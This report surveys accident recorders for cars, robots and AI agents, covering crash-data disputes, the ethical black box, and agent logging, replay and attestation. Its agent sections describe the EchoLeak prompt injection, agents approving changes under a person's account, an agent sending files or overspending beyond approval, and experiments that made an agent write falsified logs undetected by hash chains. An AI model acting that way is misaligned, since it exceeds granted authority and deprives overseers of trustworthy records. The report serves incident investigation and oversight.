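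The car's control units had survived, and the plaintiffs' side got them from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, Tesla advised switching the units on to see what remained, but a hacker known as greentheonly, who was helping the plaintiffs' lawyers, strongly advised against it. Starting a computer can overwrite stored data, so forensic examiners normally copy the memory first and work from the copy.

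The hacker examined such a copy on his laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport while the lawyers watched. He found the crash data within minutes, marked for deletion, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025). He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. He did not testify at the trial, according to The Spokesman-Review.

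Electrek, whose coverage is openly hostile to Tesla on this point, accuses the company of withholding the data and lying about it. The recovered files are strong evidence that Tesla received the snapshot, but weak evidence of why the company didn't produce it. A car might routinely mark its own copy for deletion after an upload, and a large company can fail to find a file it holds. Whatever the reason, the plaintiffs would not have had the evidence if the control units had been scrapped.

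In both crashes, a company that might be at fault held most of the evidence. The chain of custody, which is the documented history of who has held a record and could have altered it, is therefore important. In Tempe, the NTSB could partly check Uber's data against the Volvo's control modules. The modules had stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, but their figures for the car's movement matched Uber's. They could not confirm how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the investigators relied on Uber for that information.

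### The verdict and Tesla's appeal

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible. The award against Tesla was about $243 million: $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

A jury's percentages must add up to 100, so even if a crash required both an inattentive driver and a car that failed to warn him, the jury has to divide responsibility for their combined effect. The 33% is a judgement about responsibility, not an estimate that better software would have prevented a third of such crashes.

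Tesla has argued that McGee caused the crash because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed, while he looked for his phone. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that the company blames driver negligence, denies that the design was defective, and wants the court to overturn or reduce the damages.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to set aside the verdict. She said that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

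Tesla has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, and other groups filed a brief on 9 July objecting to the size of the punitive award and to any legal duty to fit cars with features that are not industry standard. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief filed the same day by the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. They want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Based on the compensatory damages awarded against Tesla, that limit would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million.

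### What cars must record

An event data recorder is a small memory in a car that saves a few seconds of data when a crash triggers it. It can store the driver's inputs, such as pedal use, and whether people were wearing seat belts. It has a much narrower purpose than a flight recorder and normally keeps nothing from an uneventful journey.

In *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, lengthened the pre-crash recording that it requires. The old rule required five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings per second. The new rule requires 20 seconds with ten readings per second, which raises the number of readings from about 10 to about 200. It doesn't add the state of the automation or the driver's gaze to the required data.

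The longer recording is not yet required. After industry groups petitioned for changes, NHTSA postponed the requirement to September 2028, when it will apply to 25% of each large manufacturer's new vehicles (Federal Register, 2026). The share rises each year and reaches 100% in September 2031, according to *USA*, a summary of the schedule by the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Many cars built before then may still save only five seconds.

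UN Regulation 157 more directly addresses who was in control. It covers automated lane-keeping systems that let drivers stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over. Such cars must have a data storage system for automated driving, which logs when the automation was activated, when it requested a handover and when the driver overrode it. This log is the fifth kind of record, the one on authority.

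On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum voted to extend its rules to fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, under separate treaties. Countries that have joined the treaty covering the Global Technical Regulation may write that regulation into their own law.

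The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally received the draft on 28 July and notified the treaty's members, who have six months from the notice to block it. The regulation therefore cannot take effect before late January 2027.

The new rules also require a data storage system. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes an amendment to the draft technical regulation that requires recording images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Negotiators changed the UN Regulation's recording specifications again in June, so the final requirements may differ.

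### Testing the rules against the two crashes

Neither UN regulation would have applied to these cars. Uber was testing in the United States, which does not use UN Regulations to approve cars, and Autopilot requires constant driver supervision. The table is still based on the assumption that both cars had the new US recorder and the Regulation 157 log.

| Question | US event data recorder, 20 seconds | UN automated-driving log |
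|---|---|---|
| Tempe: who was in control? | Not shown | The automation, until the operator turned the wheel |
| Tempe: what did the operator see? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Tempe: what did the operator do? | No braking before impact, if the recorder triggered | Overrode the system just before impact |
| Key Largo: who was in control? | Use of the accelerator, but not whether Autopilot was on | Whether Autopilot was on, and any override |
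| Key Largo: what did the driver see? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Key Largo: what did the driver do? | Speed, accelerator and braking | Any override |

The US recorder might not have saved any data from the Tempe crash. Hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car, and the Volvo lost only about 2 mph in the first 0.7 seconds. Its restraint system registered a sudden deceleration only if the car lost at least 7 mph within one second, and the airbags did not deploy. A recorder that relies on a similar trigger can miss a fatal collision with a pedestrian.

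If the recorder had triggered, its data could have misled investigators. They would have seen a car travelling towards a pedestrian for several seconds while nobody braked. With no sign that software was driving, the obvious explanation would have been a careless driver, and the data would not have shown Uber's decision to withhold the brakes. At ten readings per second, the recorder might also have missed the turn of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

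The recorder would have been more useful in Key Largo. A car at 62 mph travels about 1,800 feet in 20 seconds but only about 450 feet in five, so the data would have covered much more of the approach to the intersection and helped to test Tesla's claim about the accelerator. US rules also require manufacturers to ensure that tools for reading event data recorders are commercially available, but no similar duty covered the collision snapshot. With the recorder, the plaintiffs would not have needed Tesla's cooperation or a hacker.

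The UN log is better at recording who was in control, but "in control" has two meanings when a person supervises a machine. In both crashes, the automation was steering while the person had a duty to watch and intervene. A log entry showing that Autopilot was on would not settle who should have acted. It also would not show what the system had detected, which was the central question for the Key Largo plaintiffs.

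Images from the last seven seconds would have covered the time of both the first detection of Herzberg and Vasquez's final glance down. But if the camera faced only the road, the images would have had the same problem with darkness as the Tempe video and would not have shown the glance.

The best evidence about attention in either case came from a cabin camera that Uber had installed to monitor its own staff. Private drivers may object to continuous filming for the same reasons pilots do. But a driver-monitoring system can estimate whether a driver's eyes are on the road, and a car could store that estimate for the same 20 seconds without keeping footage of the driver's face. This record would have shown that Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact and up again one second before, but not which phone she was looking at.

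## The ethical black box for robots

In both car crashes, investigators depended on data that a company had chosen to store. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka want to take that choice away from robot makers. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), they proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder that continuously stores sensor readings and relevant internal status data. Winfield later argued in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require one in every robot.

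They argue that a record of this kind is critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that nobody can establish who is accountable without knowing this. They also doubt that the public will trust robots that lack one. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield calls investigation without a recorder "more or less impossible". That is too strong for an accident as a whole, since investigators can still question witnesses and inspect the scene, but it is about right for the robot's part. A neighbour can see that a robot drove past a woman on the floor, but not whether its sensors failed to detect her, its software classified her as furniture or its alarm failed to send.

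Going from explaining an accident to holding someone accountable for it also requires a person with the authority to obtain the robot's record. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) points out that Britain has no equivalent of its air accident investigators for robots that work among people, so after an accident at home, a family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to get the record.

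### The draft standard

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, set out a first draft of an open standard, numbered 0.1. A social robot is one designed to interact with people. The recorder is a software module that receives data from the robot's controller and sends nothing back, so that it cannot affect how the robot behaves. It stores three types of record:

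- A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its maker, the recorder and a responsible person with contact details. The robot's serial number is optional, although a care home might own several identical robots.
- A single "data data" record is an inventory of the store. It gives the number of records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the place where the next one will go.
- Many "robot data" records hold what the robot sensed, decided and did.

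Each robot data record must contain its own size, the date and time, the time on the robot's own clock and a checksum. Everything else is optional, including motor positions, battery level, sound, camera images, commands, replies and decisions. This probably reflects how much robots differ, but it means a recorder could meet the draft's requirements while storing nothing except the time.

The draft suggests recording readings from movement and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera pictures every ten seconds or less often, and commands as they occur. A person can fall in about a second, so a whole fall may happen between two readings.

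The robot's recorder overwrites its oldest data when its storage is full, as a cockpit voice recorder does. A care robot may keep running for hours after its owner falls, and the draft doesn't specify what should stop the recorder from overwriting the data from the fall.

The checksum is a short code calculated from the contents of a record. If a memory fault changes the record, the code no longer matches it. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so someone who edits a record can calculate a new one. Detecting deliberate changes requires cryptographic methods, which some recorders for software agents use.

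### A record of a missed fall

Suppose Maria, who lives alone, falls in her kitchen and calls for help, but her care robot greets her and drives on. The invented record below follows the draft's format. Only the first four fields and the last are required.

| Field and value | What it would tell an investigator |
|---|---|
| `recS 013:00128197` | The record should have 13 fields and 128,197 characters, so a shorter one is incomplete |
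| `ebbD 2026:03:14` | The date |
| `ebbT 15:20:08:000` | The time on the recorder's clock |
| `botT 15:18:53:000` | The robot's clock was 75 seconds behind, which matters when comparing the record with phone calls or door sensors |
| `batL 212` | The battery was well charged, if 255 is full |
| `actD 001:+0030.00` | The software commanded the left wheel to a certain position |
| `actV 001:+0030.00` | The wheel reached it, so this motor had not failed |
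| `micI 01:00064000:…` | A sound clip, in which the investigator can hear a faint "help" |
| `txtC hello` | The speech recogniser turned the call into "hello" |
| `decC 0042:greeting, continue route` | The robot's decision and the reason its software gave |
| `txtR Hello Maria` | What the robot answered |
| `wifi 0:00` | The robot had no network connection |
| `chkS 7B21E04D` | Whether the record has changed by accident since the recorder wrote it |

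The record shows that the robot interpreted Maria's call as a greeting and that its network was not working. Correcting either fault alone would not have led to an alarm, so an investigator who considered them one at a time might wrongly rule out both. The sound clip is also essential, because the text alone would suggest that Maria had only said hello.

The record does not show where Maria was or that she had fallen. The 2020 framework listed the robot's position among the things to record, but the draft has no field for it, or for what the robot had inferred about its user's condition. A maker could put both in a field it defines itself, but an outside investigator would then need the maker's help to read them. The decision codes have the same problem because each maker or operator chooses its own.

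The reason a robot gives for a decision also needs to be treated with care. If the robot follows fixed rules, the stated reason can name the rule that applied. But Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues warn in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that an explanation composed afterwards by a separate program may not match what happened inside the robot. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that investigators should not take a robot's account at face value, and should weigh it against evidence from human witnesses and experts.

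### Combining logs with testimony

Winfield, Jirotka and others tested this combination in RoboTIPS, a five-year project that staged accidents and had volunteers investigate them. In the 2020 framework, they first worked through a fictional case on paper. An elderly woman called Rose falls from a chair, and her robot fails to raise the alarm. A paramedic sees the robot moving "aimlessly" around the flat. The recorder shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home, and had been asking aloud for help. Rose probably did not understand its requests.

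The investigators in the story use why-because analysis, which links two events only if the second would not have happened without the first. It also covers things that should have happened but didn't. They conclude that the fall and the missed alarm were separate accidents, and that the robot did not cause the fall. A cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors, but repairing them would not have been enough, because the alarm also depended on the hub. The investigators' first two recommendations are a backup connection and a fault alert that goes to an engineer instead of Rose.

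A written case can't show how real witnesses behave. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues therefore planned a role-play (*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, 2020) in which an actor would play the robot's user, people who didn't know the plot would play the neighbour and the paramedic, and outside investigators would work out what had happened. While the pandemic delayed this, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues interviewed 22 people online (*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, 2021), each playing a neighbour who finds Rose on the floor. The interviews mainly tested whether people could enter into such a scene without distress and recall it afterwards.

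The team piloted the staged care-robot accident in Bristol in April 2022, using a humanoid robot called Pepper and five colleagues as actors. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that two investigators correctly deduced the robot's role from its log and from testimony that was "not always reliable". They had not been told the plot, but they were not complete outsiders. One of them, Grieman, describes the recorder as something "we have created" in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*. In a full version in July 2022, an expert in accident investigation and another in robot safety also reached the right answer.

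The second staged case, in June 2023, concerned a girl's unhealthy attachment to a robot dog whose behaviour a software virus had changed. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation. The investigators used testimony and the log to trace the dog's misbehaviour to its cause.

Investigators who took part in the project noticed that people describe social robots as they would a person or an animal, for example as shy. Salvini and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where it would be surprising to hear a crew call the flight controls "a bit aggressive". Investigators have to turn a word such as "aimless" into a question they can answer from the log, such as whether the robot had a destination.

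### The exoskeleton accident

The third case has the fullest published account. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes a warehouse accident that volunteers enacted in February 2024. The accident involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. This one, made by the Bristol company Tribonix, helps the wearer bend their elbows to lift up to 6 kg.

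In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to put boxes on high shelves while Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul's manager and colleagues urge Paul to take a break, but he goes back to work without waiting for another supervisor. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious.

The research team had built a recorder for the exoskeleton that stored 12 values once a second. Six were readings of muscle activity in the upper arms and the resulting signals to the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of a fault on the day, the recorder captured no muscle readings.

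Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot. The others knew their own roles and improvised their lines. Two investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, arrived after the enactment. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed six people and then read the log. The table compares the accounts in the scenario with the recorded data.

| Question | People's accounts | Recorder | Conclusion |
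|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike: yes, on purpose, with the exoskeleton's added strength. Paul: no, Mike was goading him | No movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but no muscle readings | Paul might not have pushed him, but Mike's fall remained unexplained |
| Why was Paul working alone? | He ignored advice to stop and did not wait for a supervisor | Nothing relevant | He broke the company's safety rules |
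| Why did the box fall? | Paul: the exoskeleton stopped responding. Manager: Paul was upset and may have made a wrong movement | All values fell to zero | The exoskeleton lost power |

The log conflicts with Mike's account of the scuffle, but not decisively. The recorder measured the elbows, and a person can shove someone with the shoulder or with an arm that is already straight. A quick push could also fall between two readings a second apart. The muscle readings might have shown that Paul was exerting himself, and without them the investigators were not confident in their finding.

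In the falling box case, the log contradicts the manager's theory and supports Paul's account. Winfield and colleagues treat the zeros as clear evidence of a power loss, but they also report that the debriefing showed a broken recorder could equally produce a row of zeros. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is powered up and working. Here the testimony helps to show that the power did fail, because a faulty recorder would not explain Paul's statement that the device had stopped him from protecting his face, or the stiffness of the exoskeleton that kept the paramedic from moving his arm.

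The investigators recommended keeping co-workers at a safe distance, making it mandatory to obey a manager's instruction to stop work, and redesigning the exoskeleton so that it cannot freeze under load when the power fails. They found the log hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert on their team. They also regretted not reading it before the interviews, since they could have asked more pointed questions. But an investigator who knows what the log contains may lead witnesses towards it, so it may be safer to let witnesses first give an account in their own words and then return with questions from the log.

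### What a staged accident can test

Unlike investigators of a real crash, the organisers of a staged accident know the right answer. After flight 447, nobody could check the investigators' reconstruction of what the pilot saw. But RoboTIPS made only limited use of this advantage. It did not give the same accident to a second team without the log, so its results can't show how much the recorder improved the investigation. In the exoskeleton case, interviews alone were enough to show that Paul had worked unsupervised, but the power loss would have been much harder to establish without data.

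For safety, the team also cut the power while Paul was not moving a box. The log recorded a real power failure, but only the script linked it to the falling box. The experiment therefore tested whether investigators could reconstruct the scripted accident, not whether losing power makes a wearer drop things.

There were only three cases, and the people involved overlapped. Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, notes that the accident expert Carl Macrae led all three investigations. Macrae had no part in staging the exoskeleton accident, but he had helped write the 2020 framework that it was meant to test. A co-author of the exoskeleton paper played the manufacturer's expert. Investigators who had never worked with the project might do worse, although the overlap doesn't make the findings wrong.

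Judged against the five kinds of record, the design records the machine well but says little about the person. It can store commands, touches and whatever a camera captures, but it has no dedicated field for where the user was looking, what they understood or who was in charge, although a command such as "halt" would show the user stepping in. Winkle and colleagues left open how much human-robot interaction a recorder needs to log. The exoskeleton was unusual in measuring its wearer's muscles, but the recorder lost those readings.

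### Privacy and cost

A recorder with a camera and a microphone would capture life in a home, including visitors and care workers who never agreed to be recorded. The draft makes sound and pictures optional, and overwriting limits how far back the recordings go, to 24 hours in Rose's case. These measures only partly protect privacy, and they work against the recorder's purpose, since the sound clip was the most useful field in Maria's record and overwriting can erase evidence.

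The larger gap is that the draft covers only the data and their format, and has no rules on who may access them. Winfield and colleagues cite aviation, which separates safety investigations from blame, as a model. Salvini and colleagues expect privacy to be a main obstacle to using robots' data as evidence, and describe "function creep", in which a device sold for one purpose supplies evidence for another. They also note that Apple declined to unlock a killer's phone and that Amazon resisted handing over recordings from a suspect's smart speaker, both citing their customers' rights. A robot maker could use the same argument to withhold a log that shows its own fault. A rule that lets the injured person release the data would address this better than leaving the decision to the maker.

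The main answer to the objection about cost is to share the work. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield explains that anyone may use an open standard without paying royalties, and that makers also gain data for debugging. The project also planned to publish model code. Storage is cheap. One picture every ten seconds, at the size in the draft's example, takes about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or twice that in the draft's format, which writes each byte as two characters. A crash-proof case, the programming to connect the recorder to each type of robot, and people qualified to read the results would probably cost more than storage.

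### Adoption by 2026

By late 2026 there was no public sign that any robot maker or standards body had adopted the design. Winfield promised further drafts in 2022, but the project's list of *publications and useful links* contains none after version 0.1. The list does include IEEE 7001-2021, a separate published standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which Winfield co-wrote. Tribonix lent its exoskeleton and helped to plan the experiment, but that does not amount to fitting recorders to the products it sells.

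A robot maker that chooses to install a recorder has to pay for it and creates evidence that others may use against the company. Some makers may still want one for debugging or to clear themselves after an accident, but they could do both with a private log in their own format. Makers will therefore probably adopt a common standard only if a regulator, an insurer or a large buyer such as a health service requires it.

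## Recorders for software agents

Few robots carry a recorder, but software agents usually produce a record as they run. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that passes messages between the model, its tools and the user. Because the harness handles every message, it can easily save a transcript. But the transcript may leave out what the user saw, and the harness that wrote it may have caused the failure.

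### What an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods such as HFACS to agents. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- **System factors** exist before the task begins. They include the training data, the harness and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing hidden instructions.
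- **Cognitive errors** are failures to observe, understand, decide or act. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

Suppose a coding agent has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and build a duplicate (observation), or fail to realise subscriptions need repeat billing (understanding). It might write its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists (decision), or leave out error handling (action). These labels classify the cognitive errors but don't identify their causes, which are system and contextual factors.

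To find the reason for a failure, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness, along with any written reasoning. Documentation identifies the exact version of the system and what changed in it. Tool information includes permissions, errors and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Activity logs don't capture all of this. For example, screenshots from an agent's browser may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

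Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public information shows that the filters failed, but not whether Copilot misclassified the hidden text as a user's request or classified it as malicious and followed it anyway. These failures may need different fixes. The model's written reasoning could help to tell them apart, but it doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

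### The person's side of the record

The framework treats the user mainly as a source of prompts and permissions. A human-AI team needs a fuller record, because a person may have to approve an agent's action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, lists what a record of such a decision should contain: the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, its time and any modifications.

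Recording when the approval screen opened would also help. If someone approves a 40-page contract two seconds after it appears, they almost certainly didn't read it on that screen. A ten-minute delay is weaker evidence that they did read it, because they may have been doing something else.

Ordinary software logs can fail to show who made a decision. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied his own company, a London startup that requires someone other than the author to approve each software change. In two weeks of October 2026, all 263 changes to the main version, excluding routine bot updates, had a recorded approval that satisfied this rule. But for 71 of them, the only such approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to agents, but he kept no record of which, so nobody can now establish who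 made each one.

The company's records also show little about how closely reviewers read the changes they approve. On 14 October an engineer approved eight linked changes, totalling 1,325 lines, within ten minutes and attached a written review to each. An engineer at the company told Manji that AI agents draft such reviews and that a person checks the agents' findings. The approval times can't show when anyone started checking these eight changes or how closely they checked them.

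An approval also has to apply to what the agent does. *Guarded Commits* (2026) explains that the person who approved a software change used to hold the login needed to make it. An agent may now hold that login while the person reviews the change elsewhere, so the change can go ahead without the approval. In an invented example from Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent emails a document to a press address after a user apparently clicks to confirm, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and file. The click shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account.

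Taken together, these cases suggest recording the following:

| Field | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact content of the approval screen | The screen omitted or cut off something important |
| When the screen opened and when the person answered | The person had no time to read it |
| The exact action approved, including recipient and file | The agent did something else |
| Any limits or conditions | The agent ignored them |
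| Who decided, separately from whose account submitted the decision | An agent approved the action in a person's name |

Conditions attached to an approval are easy to lose. Another two approvals at Manji's company came "with one precondition". The platform recorded them as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in with the precondition unmet.

### NovaFabric

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents. Suppose a company uses it to record a purchasing agent. A user asks for 12 chairs, a manager approves up to £600, and the agent pays £900.

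NovaFabric starts the agent's program with added code, called hooks, that intercepts calls to models and tools as they leave the program. It records what the program sent and received, whereas an ordinary log might hold only the harness's summary. In this example, the record would include the price list the agent consulted and the payment request. One model call can take several network attempts if the connection fails. Earlier versions counted each attempt separately, but the current version groups them so that a retry doesn't look like a second decision.

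NovaFabric's recorder saves each run as a folder of files called a capsule. If the recorder fails, the agent keeps working and NovaFabric notes the lost events in the capsule. Companies are more likely to install a recorder that can't halt their business, but this kind of recorder may lose events when the system is overloaded, which is when failures are likely.

Sealing is optional and protects the capsule from later changes. For each evidence file, NovaFabric calculates a hash, which is a short code that changes if the file does. It then signs the list of hashes, and can also add a timestamp from an outside service and record the signature in a log. The signature proves only that someone held a particular key, so NovaFabric separately reports how well it can tie that key to a person or organisation.

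To compare two runs, NovaFabric first pairs the model calls that match, then pairs the rest by position. A changed prompt therefore shows up as one changed call rather than as one missing call and one new one. NovaFabric also distinguishes a difference between the runs from a failure to compare them, so a missing file isn't mistaken for a change in behaviour.

Lineage links a run to the data it used and to later runs that depended on it. If the chair supplier's price list was wrong, the company could use these links to look for other affected orders. When agents share a memory, separate links show which run wrote a bad item and which runs read it.

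The project labels each feature as working today, experimental, planned or future design:

| Function | Works today | Experimental | Not yet built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Model and tool calls, a scan for known types of secret | Adapters for 11 agent frameworks | Settings that limit how much of each prompt it stores (planned) |
| Sealing | Local signature, timestamp and log | Grading of the signer's identity | A mode that seals the run or aborts it (planned) |
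| Replay | Inspection, reruns with recorded model responses | Reruns with one response changed | Recorded tool results for more frameworks (planned) |
| Comparison | Differences between two runs | Detection of gradual drift | |
| Lineage | Links in a local database | Larger databases | A protocol for sharing links between organisations (future design) |
| Human oversight | Two-person approval for releasing software or models | Records of decisions, overrides and consent | A five-level scale of approval (future design) |

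Like the ethical black box, NovaFabric covers the machine better than the people working with it. Its general records of human decisions are still experimental, and they could explain why a manager agreed to something only if they included what the approval screen showed.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

NovaFabric logs approvals and policy decisions in a hash chain, in which each entry's code depends on the entry's content and the previous code. A toy version could start with a code of 0 and, for each new entry, multiply the previous code by 7, add the number in the entry, and take the remainder after dividing by 97.

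| Entry | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User asks for 12 chairs | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Manager approves up to £600 | 7 × 12 + 600 = 684 | 5 |
| 3. Agent pays £900 | 7 × 5 + 900 = 935 | 62 |

Suppose someone later changes the approval to £900 to hide the overspending. The calculation for entry 2 now gives 984, which leaves a remainder of 14, but the stored code is 5. If the forger changes that code to 14, entry 3 should have the code 28 instead of 62.

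The forger could change that code as well, which would make the whole chain consistent. Someone outside the company could expose the forgery only if they had kept a copy of the original final code, 62. Without an outside copy, a hash chain offers little protection against the person who runs the log.

The toy rule is also easy to defeat, because an approval for £697 would give the same code as one for £600. Real chains use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make finding a second entry with the same code impractical.

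Even a perfect function can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If the recorder had written £900 for the approval at the time, the codes would have been 12, 14 and 28, and every check would pass.

### Why running it again is a new experiment

If an investigator gives the purchasing agent the same request a month later, it may stay within budget. The provider may have updated the model, or the supplier may have cut its prices. The model also chooses its words partly at random (called sampling), so it might stay within budget even if nothing has changed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore calls a rerun a new experiment, not a reproduction.

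Turning off the randomness doesn't fully solve this. A hosted model handles many customers' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of the model's calculations. Computers round numbers as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different result and sometimes a different word. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model repeated itself exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. For hosted models, it measures how often the replayed actions match the originals.

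Running the current system repeatedly can still show how often it fails, but that estimate applies to the earlier system only if nothing relevant has changed.

Recorded-response replay avoids the variation by returning the responses saved from the original run instead of calling the model. By default, NovaFabric treats the replay as failed if the program makes a request with no saved response or leaves a saved response unused. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict mode that stops at the first event that differs, so the investigator knows where to look. The paper treats a completed strict replay as proof that the run is reproducible. This holds for the program around the model, but the replay can't show that the model would give the same response again.

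It also can't show what the model would have said to a different prompt. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent asks different questions. Recorded human responses have the same limit. If an investigator replays a run with a clearer approval screen, the manager's recorded click doesn't show what the manager would have done with that screen.

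A partial replay can test a specific repair by changing one part of the system and keeping the lead-up fixed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents six small constructed incidents, including one in which an agent treats a request to trade about $1,000 as an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. A developer adds a limit to the trading tool and replays the model's recorded mistake against the new tool. If the tool refuses the order, the limit would have stopped that mistake. The tool has to actually run during the replay, because replaying its old response would show the bad trade whether or not the limit existed.

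The method gave the right verdict on all six incidents, but Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and used simulated model responses. They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which ones the tests would catch. Of these, 110 did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have caught them. A repair that passes the tests may therefore still fail when a customer phrases the request differently.

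Replay can fail even when no model is involved. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the fixed code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment for agents. With the declared settings restored, 42 matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the 26 extra matches had differed only in printed output. In one case, the same call gave the same response but changed the database differently, so an investigator who compared only responses would have missed the difference.

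### Who vouches for the recorder

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. To test whether a hash chain would help, they made the coding agent aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs.

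Harnesses can also lose information when no one has tampered with the records. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and asked for a single call. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, the records of 19 were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason. An investigator reading these records would see no sign that the model had tried anything else.

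Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the altered ones. The AI reader with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Comparing against a second record worked far better. The team kept a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and of the programs that ran. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. NovaFabric's hooks don't automatically provide an independent record, because they run inside the agent's own program on a computer that the operator usually controls.

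Comparing an agent's log with a second record can reveal a gap without showing its cause. In Zhao's example, the mail server shows four external emails but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would leave the cause undecided until another record identifies the sender.

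Nor does a second record necessarily show which model the operator was running. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares a log written by the operator's software to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. He proposes pairing it with evidence from a sealed security chip, as an aircraft pairs its logbook with a flight recorder. It would work as follows:

1. As the computer starts, the chip combines hashes of the software it loads into a few stored values. The model file can be included.
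2. An outside checker sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs its stored values together with a hash that combines the random number and the outcome in the agent's record.
4. The checker compares the stored values with those expected for the approved software and model.

If everything matches, the verdict is "Attested". If the signature is valid but the values differ, as would happen if the operator had swapped the model, the verdict is "Contested". If someone reuses an old statement, the random number is wrong and the verdict is "Expired". Sokolov produced all three verdicts, and the check also rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine statement.

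The experiment used a software imitation of the chip and stand-ins for the agent's record and the model file. It shows that the steps work together, but not that real hardware would resist a dishonest operator. Anyone relying on real hardware would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the checker. The chip can't show that the approved software recorded everything. An unmodified copy of SWE-agent could be "Attested" while it was dropping tool calls.

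### What disappears first, and who can reach the rest

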